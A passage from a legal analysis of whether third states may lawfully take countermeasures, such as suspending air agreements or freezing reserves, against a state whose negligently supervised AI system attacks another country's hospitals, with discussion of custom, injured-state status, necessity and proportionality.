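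*Third party countermeasures making custom out of ambiguous practice* argues against this inference. If conduct proves both practice and belief, the same evidence counts twice and the requirement of belief adds nothing. The article draws on Maurice Mendelson, who thought belief needs no separate proof if a practice is constant, uniform and unambiguous, takes place in a legal context, and meets no significant opposition. Sanctions do not meet that test, because governments give political reasons for them, often have another legal justification available, and face regular objections.

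The article also uses an argument by Christian Dahlman, who sees *opinio juris* as a filter. States sometimes do things they would not want every other state to do. By calling such an act a matter of national interest, a government can avoid helping to turn it into a general right. That may explain some American and British caution, since a right to suspend treaties over serious breaches could also be used against the two countries or their allies.

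The ICJ's 1969 judgment in *North Sea Continental Shelf* supports the stricter view. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that Germany had to accept a seabed boundary equally distant from the coasts, although Germany had not ratified the treaty that set out this rule. The Court held that even habitual conduct does not by itself prove that states believe the law requires it. It also asked why Germany, if it had meant to accept the treaty's rules, had not taken the obvious step of ratifying.

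One could also question whether the sanctioning states believed in the right. If the United States and Britain did, they could have supported the Commission's draft of 2000. In 1990, Linos-Alexandre Sicilianos attributed Western opposition to the link between countermeasures by third states and the disputed idea of international crimes. But the Commission had dropped that idea by 2000, and the two governments still objected.

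*North Sea* is less damaging to C than it first appears, however, because it concerned an alleged obligation, while C involves only a permission. States can draw an equidistant boundary because it is convenient, so the practice is little evidence that they felt bound. When a government openly stops performing a treaty, there is at least some reason to conclude that it thinks it is allowed to, unless there are signs that it was knowingly taking a legal risk.

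Supporters of inference can also cite *Nicaragua v Colombia* (2023), in which the ICJ had to decide whether a state's seabed rights beyond 200 nautical miles from its own coast can extend within 200 miles of another state's coast. The Court found that the great majority of states submitting claims to a UN commission had kept them outside other states' 200-mile zones. It treated this restraint as evidence of *opinio juris*, even if states were "motivated in part by considerations other than a sense of legal obligation", so mixed motives do not prevent a court from inferring belief.

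But the practice in that case consisted of formal claims to legal rights, and it was widespread, largely uniform and built up over many years. Sanctions are selective, and a minority of states impose most of them. A court could therefore follow the 2023 judgment and still refuse to infer a belief about the law from the suspensions of landing rights.

The ICJ's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v United States* is a closer parallel, because it also concerned a claimed permission. The Court asked whether states had acquired a right to support opposition movements abroad whose cause seemed especially worthy. It found that states had not invoked such a right to justify their conduct, and that the United States had given reasons of policy, not law. It declined to attribute to governments legal views they had not put forward themselves. Jackson and Paddeu rely on this point against Dawidowicz.

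The Chatham House paper takes a middle position. A court might infer that a government believed it had a right to take countermeasures if it identified the target's breach and demanded compliance first, as it would before a countermeasure. A court might also infer this if the public record contained no sign that the government thought its act was lawful on other grounds and no admission that the act was unlawful. But a government that froze a central bank's assets because it thought immunity did not apply would not have shown this belief, even if it was wrong about immunity.

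This test is sensible, but C's best precedents do not clearly pass it. The American law that ended South African Airways' flights included notice and demands, but its sponsor denied that the suspension would breach the air agreement. Britain named Yugoslavia's abuses in 1998, but only after saying that Britain's own treaty required a year's notice.

The stricter view is therefore the better one for most of the practice so far, but governments should not have to use the word "countermeasure". It would be enough for C to say that A's breach of a duty owed to all states entitled C to stop performing the air treaty.

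The recent national positions also reduce the need to infer states' legal views from their conduct. Poland, the Netherlands, Ireland, Italy and Austria have all taken part in the EU's measures against Russia and have all said that third states may take countermeasures in some circumstances. Their conduct and statements together are the best evidence that the same states both use such measures and think the law allows them. But these states are few, and the United States, Britain and Canada have not joined them in claiming the right.

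### Scholarly opinion on the present law

More writers say that third states may take countermeasures than say that they may not, but many of the supporters rely on the same research. Oona Hathaway, Maggie Mills and Thomas Poston argue that both elements of custom, state practice and legal belief, are present and that the belief can be tacit. Several other supporters cite Tams, Katselli Proukaki or Dawidowicz and add little new evidence, so together they carry much less weight than the same number of separate studies would.

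Critics doubt the evidence for a right to third-state countermeasures more than they object to the idea. Vladyslav Lanovoy, reviewing Dawidowicz's book, found the practice unclear and the discussion of *opinio juris* thin, and Carlo Focarelli was also unconvinced. The 2025 article concludes that custom does not yet permit such countermeasures but acknowledges a possible gradual shift. Dias also finds insufficient evidence of a right at present, but she is more optimistic about where the law is going and sees growing support since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

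Jackson and Paddeu stand between the two camps. They think the two elements of custom should be applied flexibly, since few accepted rules would survive very close scrutiny. Even so, they conclude that "the best that can be said is that the law remains uncertain". Michael Schmitt and Sean Watts also call the matter unsettled and see no clear obstacle to either view. That the law is unsettled seems the fairest reading of the evidence, since there have been recent statements of support but the main sanctioning states have made none.

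Uncertainty about whether the right exists is nearly as bad for C as a finding that it doesn't, because C has to prove the rule that excuses its breach.

The best-known collective endorsement of the right is a 2005 resolution on obligations *erga omnes* by the Institute of International Law, a private association of leading international lawyers. It declared that after a "widely acknowledged grave breach", all states to which such an obligation is owed may take non-forcible countermeasures, under conditions similar to those for a specially affected state. The resolution carries weight as expert opinion, but the Institute does not speak for governments, and the resolution predates nearly all the national statements in the table.

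Its conditions would also be hard for C to meet. The breach must be widely acknowledged, so C would need other governments to accept its account before it stopped the flights, and the certainty of its own investigators would not be enough. C would also have to persuade those governments that A's failure was grave. A dispute over what A's officials knew about a company's software might take months to resolve.

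## Legal routes that avoid the disputed right

If third states may not take countermeasures, C can still do more than withdraw favours from A. It may itself qualify as an injured state, help B, or bring a claim. In extreme cases, it may be able to rely on a Security Council order or the plea of necessity. Few of these routes would let C stop A's flights in the hospital case, but some would be useful in other ways.

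### Specially affected states

The simplest route for C is to show that A's breach injured C too, since an injured state's right to take countermeasures is not in dispute. If A owed the duty to a group of states or to all states, Article 42(b)(i) requires C to show that the breach specially affected it. The International Law Commission gave the example of pollution on the high seas. All parties to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea have an interest in clean oceans, but a state is injured if toxic waste reaches its beaches or forces it to close its fisheries. The Commission set no minimum level of harm, but the breach must affect the state in a way that "distinguishes it from the generality of other States". Whether it does depends on the facts and on the purpose of the duty.

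Several states can meet this test at once. If the attack spreads from B's hospitals to a few in C, C is injured alongside B. C would also have a reasonable argument if many of its citizens were patients in B when the networks failed. Fear of what the system might do next is not enough, because every other state has the same reason to be afraid.

The United States has reportedly claimed that Russia's invasion specially affected the allies who had financed Ukraine, an attempt to extend the category of injured states to a victim's supporters. In February 2024, according to *United States Urges the Seizure of Russian Frozen Assets*, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said there was a "strong international law, economic, and moral case" for unlocking the value of Russia's assets. Her remark is consistent with either a claim of injury or third-state countermeasures. Buatte (2026), in *From Deep Freeze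 to Seize*, argues that G7 countries would do best to present a seizure as a countermeasure. If those countries were themselves injured, they could do so without settling whether third states may take countermeasures.

Jackson and Paddeu do not say whether they find the American claim convincing. In its favour, the Commission left open what kind of effect counts, and the cost of supporting Ukraine sets its main backers apart from most countries. But the United States chose to give that support. If voluntary aid made a state injured, any government could acquire the right to take countermeasures by giving aid, and the distinction between injured and third states would mean little. Neighbours that had to take in large numbers of refugees have a better claim. C should therefore not expect to become an injured state by sending engineers and money to B's hospitals.

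### Duties that depend on everyone's compliance

Article 42(b)(ii) covers duties that each state performs only because the others do. Under a disarmament treaty, a state gives up weapons on the understanding that its rivals will too. If one state secretly rearms, all the others are injured, even if none has suffered measurable damage. The International Law Commission also mentions treaties creating nuclear-free zones, and the Antarctic Treaty, under which a new claim to territory by one party would injure the rest.

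A treaty limiting AI could work in the same way. Suppose its parties agree not to train systems above a certain size, and each accepts the limit only because its competitors do. If A then secretly trains a much larger system, it removes the other parties' reason for accepting the limit. As an injured state, C could suspend its air treaty with A if it met the ordinary conditions for countermeasures.

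A countermeasure is better for C than the remedy in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets any party respond to such a breach by suspending the broken treaty, even towards parties that have complied. If C wants AI development to stay limited, it gains little by freeing itself from the limits. A countermeasure lets it keep the AI treaty in force and put pressure on A through the flights.

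Not every AI treaty would create interdependent duties, and not every breach of such a duty would injure the other parties. A duty on each party to inspect its own laboratories would not qualify, because C's inspections still protect people when A neglects its own. The Commission wanted the category to be narrow, and it warned against confusing interdependent duties with human rights and environmental duties, which states do not owe on an "all or nothing" basis. A late report to the treaty's secretariat would not injure any state in this sense, while a secret training run far above the limit probably would.

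A treaty on dangerous AI could avoid the uncertainty by stating which parties may respond to a breach and how. Special rules of this kind take precedence over the Articles on State Responsibility. No such treaty exists yet, so this route is mainly useful to people who might draft one.

### A danger to every state

Identifying an injured state is harder when a system threatens the whole world. If it threatens all states equally, no state is specially affected. The shared threat also does not make states' duties interdependent, because C can go on supervising its own laboratories however badly A supervises A's.

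Urs nevertheless thinks that some breaches harming the global commons might injure every state. The wording of Article 42 is too narrow for this, because it requires a radical change in the other states' position "with respect to the further performance of the obligation". But the Commission's commentary is broader and also covers breaches that radically affect the other states' enjoyment of their rights. Under the commentary, a system that made the world's networks unusable might injure every state. However, the Commission expected interdependent duties to arise mainly from treaties, so C would be extending the category beyond its expected use.

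C has a better argument if A owes the duty of prevention separately to each country that the system puts at risk, rather than to the world as a whole. The duty may work like customary rules on shared rivers, which the Commission thought can create individual duties between the countries along them. C would then be injured under Article 42(a), because A broke a duty to C. C might not have to wait for harm, since the law of responsibility has no general requirement of damage.

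That argument works only if customary law imposes a duty of continuous care outside environmental law, which is doubtful. The risk to C must also be real. A system that attacks any hospital it can reach endangers C, while one that exploits a fault found only in B's software may not. Even if the argument succeeds, C's countermeasure must be commensurate with its own injury, and exposure to a risk justifies a weaker response than the loss of a hospital network would.

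### Helping the injured state

B is plainly injured and may take countermeasures. Jackson and Paddeu examined five ways another state might take part. If C has a right to take countermeasures itself, all five are lawful. The table shows their conclusions for a state without that right, with examples adapted to the hospital case.

| Form of help | Example | Lawful for C? |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated but separate measures | B and C each suspend A's landing rights | No, because C needs its own excuse |
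| Secondment | C lends B a cyber unit that works only under B's direction | Yes, because the unit's acts count as B's |
| Joint operation | B and C break into A's networks together | No, because the acts count as C's too |
| Assistance | C gives B intelligence or equipment for B's countermeasure | Plausibly |
| Proxy countermeasure | C suspends A's landing rights because B asks it to | No |

C's plan for the flights falls under the first or last row, and both are unlawful if C has no right of its own. B's request would not give C that right. In the Commission's draft of 2000, a request only limited a right that the third state already had. Jackson and Paddeu compare the position to a contract. If X breaks its contract with Y, Z cannot refuse to perform its own contract with X just because Y asks it to.

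They found almost no practice that points the other way. The best candidate is from 1980, when nine European governments announced sanctions on Iran over the American hostages in Tehran. Iran owed its duty to protect the embassy to the United States individually, so the Europeans had no obvious legal interest of their own. But their measures included smaller embassy staffs, new visa requirements and limits on arms sales, most of which look like retorsion.

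Secondment is lawful in principle but rare, because governments seldom give up all control over units they lend. A also might not accept that a powerful state's cyber unit had become B's for the purpose.

That leaves assistance, which Jackson and Paddeu consider the most important form in practice. C must not breach any duty it owes A by helping B. For example, if C and A have agreed to keep each other's defence information secret, C may not tell B about A's technical weaknesses. Dias gives funds, intelligence, training and equipment as examples of help that is lawful when no such duty prohibits it.

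C must also avoid complicity under Article 16, which applies only if the act C assists is wrongful and would also be wrongful if C committed it. Dias argues that a lawful countermeasure is not a wrongful act, so C can freely assist one. Jackson and Paddeu find this plausible, though they hesitate because there may be reason to tolerate countermeasures but not to involve more states in them. They borrow an example from criminal law theory, in which a mother diverts a runaway train from her daughter and kills two other children. The law might permit her to favour her own child yet forbid a stranger to help her.

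Dias's answer seems better, because the two children in the example had done nothing wrong, whereas a lawful countermeasure is aimed at a state that has broken the law and can end the measure by complying. In many cases the question will not arise. If B suspends a treaty that binds only A and B, the same act could not be wrongful for C, so Article 16 does not apply to C's help. The question matters more if B breaks into A's data centre, because C would also be bound by the rules protecting A from intrusion. If B's operation proved disproportionate, C could be responsible for knowingly helping.

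Assistance therefore lets C contribute to pressure that it could not lawfully apply itself. B may have no flights worth suspending, but with C's intelligence and equipment it might disable the servers attacking its hospitals. B would still decide whether to act, and if it prefers to negotiate, C has no countermeasure to assist.

### Bringing a claim

If A owed the duty to all states, C can make a formal claim under Article 48 without showing any injury. C must give A notice, though not necessarily in writing, and would normally say what it wants A to do. Any state may protest without making a formal claim, so the claim adds little pressure. Its main advantages are that A cannot dismiss C as having no legal interest, and that a detailed notice makes it harder for A to later deny knowing about the system.

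The claim is easiest to make when C asks only for a declaration that A is in breach, or for the breach to stop. If C also asks for reparation on B's behalf, it would in practice need the support of B's government, because that government can speak with authority for B's interest. C cannot demand anything that B could not.

Unlike a diplomatic note, a court's judgment binds A. Several claims of this kind have reached the ICJ under the torture and genocide conventions. Urs adds an earlier whaling dispute, in which the Court in effect let Australia sue Japan without showing any injury, though it did not expressly say that Japan owed its duties under the whaling convention to all the parties.

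The usual obstacle is jurisdiction, which *Standing to Bring Claims for Environmental Harm in Areas beyond National Jurisdiction* treats as separate from standing. C would have nowhere to sue unless A had accepted a court's jurisdiction in a treaty or by a general declaration. Litigation is also slow. The ICJ can order interim measures while a case is pending, but a judgment usually takes years, and an AI system can do a lot of damage in that time.

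### Duties after a serious breach of a peremptory norm

Article 41 requires all states to cooperate through lawful means to end a serious breach of a peremptory norm. It also forbids them to recognise the resulting situation as lawful or to help maintain it. A breach is serious if it is gross or systematic. According to the Commission, a gross breach is a flagrant attack on the values the norm protects, and a systematic breach is organised and deliberate.

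The duty to cooperate gives C no new power, because it requires states to use "lawful means" without defining which means are lawful. The Commission also acknowledged in 2001 that the duty might go beyond existing law. The duty of non-recognition is better established. After Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, the Security Council declared the annexation void and no state recognised it. But this duty suits claims to territory better than computer systems. If A lets a group use AI to hunt down a minority, there may be nothing for other states to recognise.

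The duty not to assist could have more effect. Suppose a treaty requires C to supply A with computer chips, and A uses them to run a system that is carrying out genocide. The Commission considered it evident that a duty arising directly under a peremptory norm prevails over a conflicting treaty duty. On that basis, C could arguably withhold the chips without relying on countermeasures. Retorsion would not cover this, because C had promised by treaty to supply them.

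This reasoning covers only performance that would help maintain the crime. Ordinary passenger flights would not, so C would have to keep honouring the air treaty. The reasoning also requires a breach of a peremptory norm, which excludes most accidents and probably the attack on B's hospitals.

### The Security Council

A Security Council order to stop A's flights would override the air treaty and so give C everything it wants. C would not have to prove that A had broken a duty owed to C, or even broken international law, because the Council acts on a threat to peace.

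The order would be hard to get because the United States and China, which host most of the leading AI laboratories, can each veto it. A draft that fails has no legal effect, however many members voted for it. In 1980 the nine European governments said their sanctions on Iran were "in accordance with the Security Council Resolution", although a veto had blocked it. The draft showed political support for the measures, but it could not have excused a breach of treaty.

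The Council is therefore a realistic option mainly when the host is a smaller state that no permanent member would protect. Even then, the members would have to agree that the AI system threatens international peace, and they might prefer an inspection or a deadline to a flight ban.

### Necessity

Necessity excuses a breach even if the other state has committed no earlier wrong. C would not have to show what A's officials knew, to whom A owed its duty, or whether A had been careless. That would remove most of the difficulties in C's case, but C would have to meet the strict conditions in Article 25.

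Necessity requires that C's act be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and that it not seriously harm an essential interest of A or of the international community. C cannot rely on necessity if the duty it breaks rules out the plea, or if C itself contributed substantially to the danger. The Commission accepted that the protected interest can belong to the international community as a whole, so C could invoke necessity against a system that threatened everyone, even if C was no more exposed than other states.

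In an early example that also involved a shared interest, Russia banned seal hunting in part of the high seas in 1893 because it feared that hunters would exterminate the herd before states could agree on limits. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that had run aground outside British waters and was spilling oil towards the Cornish coast. Britain had tried other remedies first, and no state protested. But it gave no legal justification, so the episode is better evidence of what other states will tolerate than of what Britain believed the law to be.

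The requirement of an imminent danger is a serious obstacle in AI cases. In the Danube case the ICJ accepted that a distant danger can count as imminent if it is already certain and inevitable. Few predictions about AI could meet that standard. The Commission allowed for some scientific uncertainty if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the danger. An attack in progress would qualify, but a forecast that a laboratory may lose control of its next model probably would not.

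Even during an attack, necessity would not excuse stopping A's flights. The plea fails if C has any other lawful means, including cooperation with other states, even if it costs more or is less convenient. Stopping the flights would only put pressure on A's government, which might refuse to give in, and would not itself stop the system.

Necessity fits better when C's act removes the danger directly. If the system were about to reach C's hospitals, C might block data traffic from A despite a telecommunications treaty requiring C to carry it. C would have to block no more than necessary and could not cut off A's emergency services. Once the danger had passed, C would have to restore the connection. It might also owe A compensation for material losses. In the Danube case, Hungary accepted that it would owe such compensation even if its plea of necessity succeeded.

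## A worked case of third states responding to a host state

Suppose other states join C. The system in A disables B's hospital networks for several weeks, patients die, and the attack costs B 3 billion euros. B sends A the evidence and asks it to shut down the data centre. A could do so in an afternoon, but refuses. At B's request, C and seven other unharmed states suspend their air agreements with A, and each suspension costs A 150 million euros a year. Two more states together freeze 20 billion euros of A's central bank reserves. If losing the use of that money costs A 3 per cent a year, the freeze costs it 600 million euros a year. The ten states' measures therefore cost A 1.8 billion euros a year, and after 20 months their combined cost exceeds B's loss.

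Two variations change the legal position a good deal. In one, the system spreads through networks in forty countries. In the other, the system has harmed nobody, but A's own testing institute reported that the system could break into hospitals abroad, and A's government read the report and did nothing.

### The four links in each version

| Link | Harm to one state | Harm to many states | No harm yet |
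|---|---|---|---|
| A committed a breach | Holds | Holds for the time when A could have stopped the spread | Arguable |
| A owed the duty to all states | Arguable, because patients died | Arguable, on stronger grounds | Arguable if nobody could confine the system to one country |
| Third states may take countermeasures | Arguable but unproved | Arguable but unproved; injured states do not need it | Probably breaks |
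| The measures meet the conditions | Can hold | Can hold | Probably breaks |

With one victim state, the breach is the easiest element to establish, because A knew of the attack, could have ended it and refused. Whether A owed the duty to all states depends on the deaths. If the system had cost B the same 3 billion euros by crippling its banks and had killed nobody, C could not rely on the right to life. The case would resemble the pollution of a shared river, and C would probably fail to show that A owed the duty to all states.

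If a court found that third states have no right to take countermeasures, the eight states would have breached their air agreements. The two that froze the reserves could still argue that immunity restrains only courts, and that their freeze therefore broke no duty and needed no excuse.

If the system spreads to forty countries, C can argue more convincingly that all states share an interest in containing it. A gains a new factual defence, because copies now run on machines it cannot reach. Each state whose networks the system damaged is also an injured state with the ordinary right to respond. If C is one of them and lost 100 million euros, it no longer needs the disputed right of third states to respond. But its suspension costs A 150 million euros a year, so the total passes C's own loss after eight months. As an injured state, C would have a firmer right to act than a third state, but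 its response might be more tightly limited.

Even if the system has harmed nobody, A may be in breach of a continuous duty of care, and may owe that duty to everyone the system could reach. The case for third-state countermeasures probably fails anyway, because most governments that accept them have in mind serious breaches or violations of peremptory norms, and ignoring a test report is hard to describe as either.

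### Demand, notice and negotiation

The ordinary conditions require an injured state to demand compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate, but no text specifies who must do this when third states act. According to the commentary in *Countermeasures*, these steps are meant to give a state a chance to answer the claim against it, and to reconsider once it knows what measures are coming. B's demand can therefore serve for everyone, since A learns from it what to stop. But A does not learn from it that C is about to suspend a particular treaty, so each of the ten should announce its own measure.

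They could do this in one document. Dawidowicz finds that states usually issue joint statements before taking such measures, asking the wrongdoer to comply and warning it of what may follow. He thinks they do so because coordinated pressure works better, not because they believe the law requires it.

The two states that freeze the reserves can act before giving notice, under the exception for urgent measures. That exception exists because a government could otherwise withdraw its money as soon as it was warned. It does not apply to the other eight states, because A cannot move its landing rights out of their reach.

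Negotiation is more awkward, because A could face eleven governments with different ideas of what it must do. This is close to the danger the ICJ described in 1966. The limits on third states' claims help a little, because the ten can seek reparation only in the interest of B or its patients. If A shuts the system down and B settles for 1 billion euros, the ten cannot demand the other 2 billion on B's behalf.

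Jackson and Paddeu note that some doubt remains about whether custom requires notice and an offer to negotiate. C would be unwise to rely on that doubt, because it is already asking a court to accept one disputed rule and sending A a letter would take almost no effort.

### Whether B must ask

James Crawford compared countermeasures taken at a victim's request to collective self-defence, according to Lim and Mitchell. The ICJ has held that a third state may use force in collective self-defence only at the request of the state under attack.

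When B is the only victim, third states should take countermeasures only if B requests them, even though Article 54 does not mention a request. A may retaliate against B, and B may prefer quiet talks. The request should also cover the particular measure, since B might want the flights stopped but fear a financial crisis next door if A loses access to its reserves.

C could object that B should have no veto because A broke a duty owed to C as well. C can demand an end to the breach without B's permission, but a demand does B little harm, while a countermeasure could wreck a settlement that B has nearly reached. The objection is stronger if B's government stays silent because it depends on A for loans or energy. The duty protects the lives of B's patients, and in that case their government's silence is poor evidence of what they want.

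Forty injured states would rarely agree on a common request, so a request from one of them should be enough for third states to take measures in proportion to that state's own injury. If the system has harmed nobody, there is no injured state to make a request, and the case for acting depends entirely on how serious A's breach is.

### How grave the breach must be, and how well proved

Crawford's formula requires a breach to be both gross and well attested, and A's conduct could meet one requirement without the other. A two-day delay while A's engineers check B's evidence is not a gross breach, but a three-week refusal while patients die may well be. The same suspension of flights could therefore be unlawful on the second day of the attack but defensible on the twentieth.

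The Institute of International Law would also require other states to have widely acknowledged the breach. Dawidowicz argues that the law contains no such condition. Every state may on its own demand an end to a breach of a duty owed to all, and he sees no reason why enforcing that demand should depend on what other states have acknowledged. But a mistaken countermeasure deprives A of something C owes it, which is worse for A than the time wasted by a mistaken demand.

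Proof is also harder to get than in most of the earlier cases. The world could see Russian troops cross into Ukraine, but the best evidence about an AI system may be in the logs of a data centre that A controls. Crawford worried that when states take countermeasures, the target's responsibility may be "merely asserted, not demonstrated". C's case for countermeasures would be much stronger if a second country's investigators had confirmed B's findings, or if the company had admitted that the attack came from its system.

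Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, one of Crawford's predecessors as rapporteur, wanted an official finding first. In 1995 he proposed that the General Assembly or the Security Council assess the situation and the ICJ then decide whether there had been a serious breach. Most Commission members and most governments rejected the plan because they thought it conflicted with the UN Charter, and critics added that a genocide might be over before the Court ruled. An attack lasting a few weeks would certainly be over by then. A quick inspection by outside engineers would be more useful, and if A refused to admit them, its denials would be less convincing.

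### If the Security Council or a court takes up the dispute

Third states need not stop their countermeasures just because the Security Council is discussing A. Dawidowicz points out that states took measures against Argentina, Iraq, Burundi, Yugoslavia and Sudan while the Council was dealing with those crises, and the measures against Syria continued after the Council acted in 2013. He argues that third states may still take countermeasures to the extent that the Council is ineffective, provided that the countermeasures do not conflict with a resolution or with other duties under the Charter.

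If the Council gives A 60 days to admit inspectors and doesn't mention flights, the ten can keep their measures in place, though they may prefer to pause them, since an inspection is part of what they wanted. If the Council orders every member to ban A's airlines, the eight no longer need to justify their measures as countermeasures, but the two states freezing reserves still might.

If a dispute is before a court and the wrongful act has ceased, the injured state must suspend its countermeasures. *Countermeasures* explains that the state can then ask the court for interim protection instead. The Security Council does not count as a court under this rule.

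Suppose A shuts the system down and B sues A for 3 billion euros in the ICJ. B would have to suspend any countermeasures of its own. The rule requiring this does not clearly cover C, which is not a party to the case. C should stop too, because otherwise B could use friendly states to keep up the pressure that the rule requires it to drop.

### Proportionality when the injury is someone else's

The measures do not become unlawful just because their cost passes 3 billion euros after 20 months. Under Article 51, proportionality depends on the gravity of the breach and "the rights in question" as well as the loss. The 3 billion covers only B's financial loss. The deaths of B's patients, and A's refusal to act when it could have saved them, allow a stronger response.

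The total cost is also a poor guide to whether the measures are still useful. A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, quotes Federica Paddeu's remark that proportionality "establishes a functional connection between the ends and the means". The end here is to make A stop the attack and compensate B. When A has lost 3 billion euros, B has still received nothing, because countermeasures impose a cost on A without paying B what A owes.

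B's loss may also keep growing. The ten states' measures cost A 150 million euros a month. If the attack continues and costs B at least that much each month on top of the first 3 billion, the total cost to A will never reach B's total loss. If A ends the attack and owes only compensation, B's loss stops growing and each further month of pressure is harder to justify. The states freezing the reserves could then release 17 billion and keep 3 billion as security for B's claim, which would reduce the yearly cost of the freeze from 600 million to 90 million.

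Even the cost of the freeze is uncertain. The frozen sum is almost seven times B's loss, while the yearly cost of the freeze is only a fifth of that loss. The yearly cost is normally the fairer figure, because A will get the money back. But a central bank holds reserves for emergencies, and if A's currency collapsed and it could not pay for imported medicine, the harm would be far greater than the yearly cost of 3 per cent.

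The commentary in *Countermeasures* cites a UN committee that distinguished between pressuring a government and inflicting suffering on the country's most vulnerable people. The two states should therefore release money for food and medicine from the start, whatever the running total is.

A measure can also be disproportionate because a better one was available. In 2007 an arbitral tribunal considered a Mexican tax that harmed American investors, which Mexico defended as a countermeasure against the United States. The tribunal held that the tax was disproportionate because Mexico could have pursued its aim without impairing the protection of investors. The Commission thought a measure is more likely to be proportionate if it concerns the same duty as the breach or a closely related one. Air travel has little to do with AI, so if C also had a treaty that gave A's computing firms access to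 C's market, suspending that treaty would be easier to defend.

### Judging the measures singly or together

None of the ten measures looks excessive on its own. Each air suspension costs A 5 per cent of B's loss every year, so it would take 20 years to match that loss. If the two freezing states hold equal shares of the reserves, each freeze costs A 300 million a year and would take ten years to match it.

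One can reasonably argue that each measure should be judged on its own. Jackson and Paddeu explain that states coordinating their measures each remain responsible for their own conduct. C cannot control the other nine states, and it would be odd if its suspension became unlawful because another state joined in.

But B suffered only one injury. If each state could measure its response against the whole injury and ignore the other states' responses, a hundred states could together cost A 15 billion euros a year, five times what B lost. The proportionality limit would weaken with every state that joined. Lim and Mitchell quote Crawford's view that proportionality would be "a key concern" when states act collectively. The abandoned draft of 2000 would have required states to cooperate to meet the conditions for countermeasures, but no binding rule or judgment has settled the point.

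The better approach is to assess the total of all the measures, but judge each state by what it knew about the others' measures when it began or renewed its own. C's suspension then does not become unlawful the moment a tenth state acts, but C must consider the new total at its next review. The ten states could also agree on a ceiling in advance and divide it between them. Any countermeasures B takes should also count towards that ceiling.

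Unfriendly acts that break no duty, known as retorsion, should not count toward the cost of the countermeasures, even though they add to A's losses. If two of the eight states had no air agreement with A, closing their airports to its airline would ordinarily be retorsion. The cost of the countermeasures would then fall to 1.5 billion a year and would take 24 months to match B's loss, although A would be losing as much as before.

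The two variations show how much the result depends on the injury. If the system cost ten countries 3 billion euros each, the same measures would take almost 17 years to match the loss. If it has harmed nobody, there is no loss to match. C could point to the gravity of A's breach, but Article 51 takes gravity into account alongside an injury, so gravity alone would support at most a light and brief measure.

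### Enforcement and abuse

The best reason to allow third-state countermeasures is that some grave breaches leave no injured state able to respond. The attack may have left B's government barely functioning, or A's own government may be using the system to hunt down a minority at home. If only injured states could take countermeasures, the worst breaches might draw the weakest response. Dawidowicz lists Cambodia, Uganda and Burma among the crises in which the Security Council took no enforcement action. Bruno Simma told the Commission that leaving such breaches to the United Nations "bordered on cynicism".

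Opponents can reply that third states have other ways to help, and that the measures may not work. Dawidowicz himself thinks they have been less effective than many people hoped. But the alternatives often fail too, so this is more a reason to keep expectations modest than to ban the measures. The argument from necessity does, however, apply less widely than its supporters sometimes suggest. In the main version of the case, B is willing and able to respond, so C's suspension adds pressure but isn't needed to ensure a response.

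The most serious objection is that powerful states would choose their targets. In 1850 Britain blockaded the Greek port of Piraeus because Greece had refused to compensate a British subject, Don Pacifico, for the losses a mob had caused him. Jackson and Paddeu cite an inter-American legal committee that listed fourteen Western interventions in Latin America. They also quote Brazil's 1992 complaint to the United Nations that recognising countermeasures "actually heightened" the inequality of states.

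The invented case has the same problem. Only a state that holds another's reserves can freeze them, and few states hold 20 billion euros of another state's reserves. Eight governments might suspend flights with a small host, but they would hesitate to suspend them with the United States or China. A small country could therefore lose 1.8 billion euros a year for the same carelessness that might cost a large country nothing.

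Dawidowicz replies that states have not abused these measures so far. They have generally responded to breaches that many other states had acknowledged, and they have more often ignored atrocities than looked for excuses to punish. This is a good answer to the fear of invented pretexts, but not to the charge of selectivity, because a state that ignores most breaches is choosing which ones to punish.

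Still, selective enforcement is a weak defence for a host that let patients die, because its breach is no less real if other hosts escaped countermeasures. The objection is a better argument for strict conditions on third-state countermeasures than for a ban, especially the conditions that the breach be grave and that C publish its evidence. These would make it harder to invent a case against a small host, though they would not make any state act against a large one.

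### States that do not take part

State D keeps its flights to A and goes on buying A's goods. Lim and Mitchell argue that it may do so, and that only a UN body, normally the Security Council but possibly the General Assembly, could oblige it to join the countermeasures. They draw on the law of neutrality, which protects states that stay out of a war. The analogy is loose, since A and B are not at war, but D hardly needs it. If third states have a right to take countermeasures, D can decline to use it.

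The rules against helping a wrongdoer still apply to D. Lim and Mitchell distinguish ordinary trade from military supplies when they apply these rules. In the hospital case, the closest distinction is between buying A's wheat and renting the company the processors that run the system. If those processors are in D, D is also a host, with its own duty of prevention.

C may not aim its measures at D. If a treaty between C and D lets D's airline stop in C on its way to A, C must keep allowing those stops, because A's breach does not excuse C for breaking its treaty with D. If D's airline only loses passengers who used to connect to A's flights, D cannot complain, since it had no right to those passengers.

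Lim and Mitchell also think it would be disproportionate to penalise companies in other countries for ordinary trade with the target. A simpler test is whether the penalty breaches a duty owed to D. If it does, A's conduct cannot excuse the breach.

Private companies may also have rights of their own. In 2008 another tribunal heard a claim by an American company, Corn Products International, over Mexico's tax. As *Countermeasures* records, the tribunal held that a countermeasure may affect the interests of others but not their rights, and that the North American trade agreement gave investors rights separate from those of their governments. Mexico therefore could not use its complaint against the United States as a defence against the company's claim. If an investment treaty between A and C gave A's airline similar rights, the airline might be able to claim compensation from C even if the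 suspension was lawful towards A.
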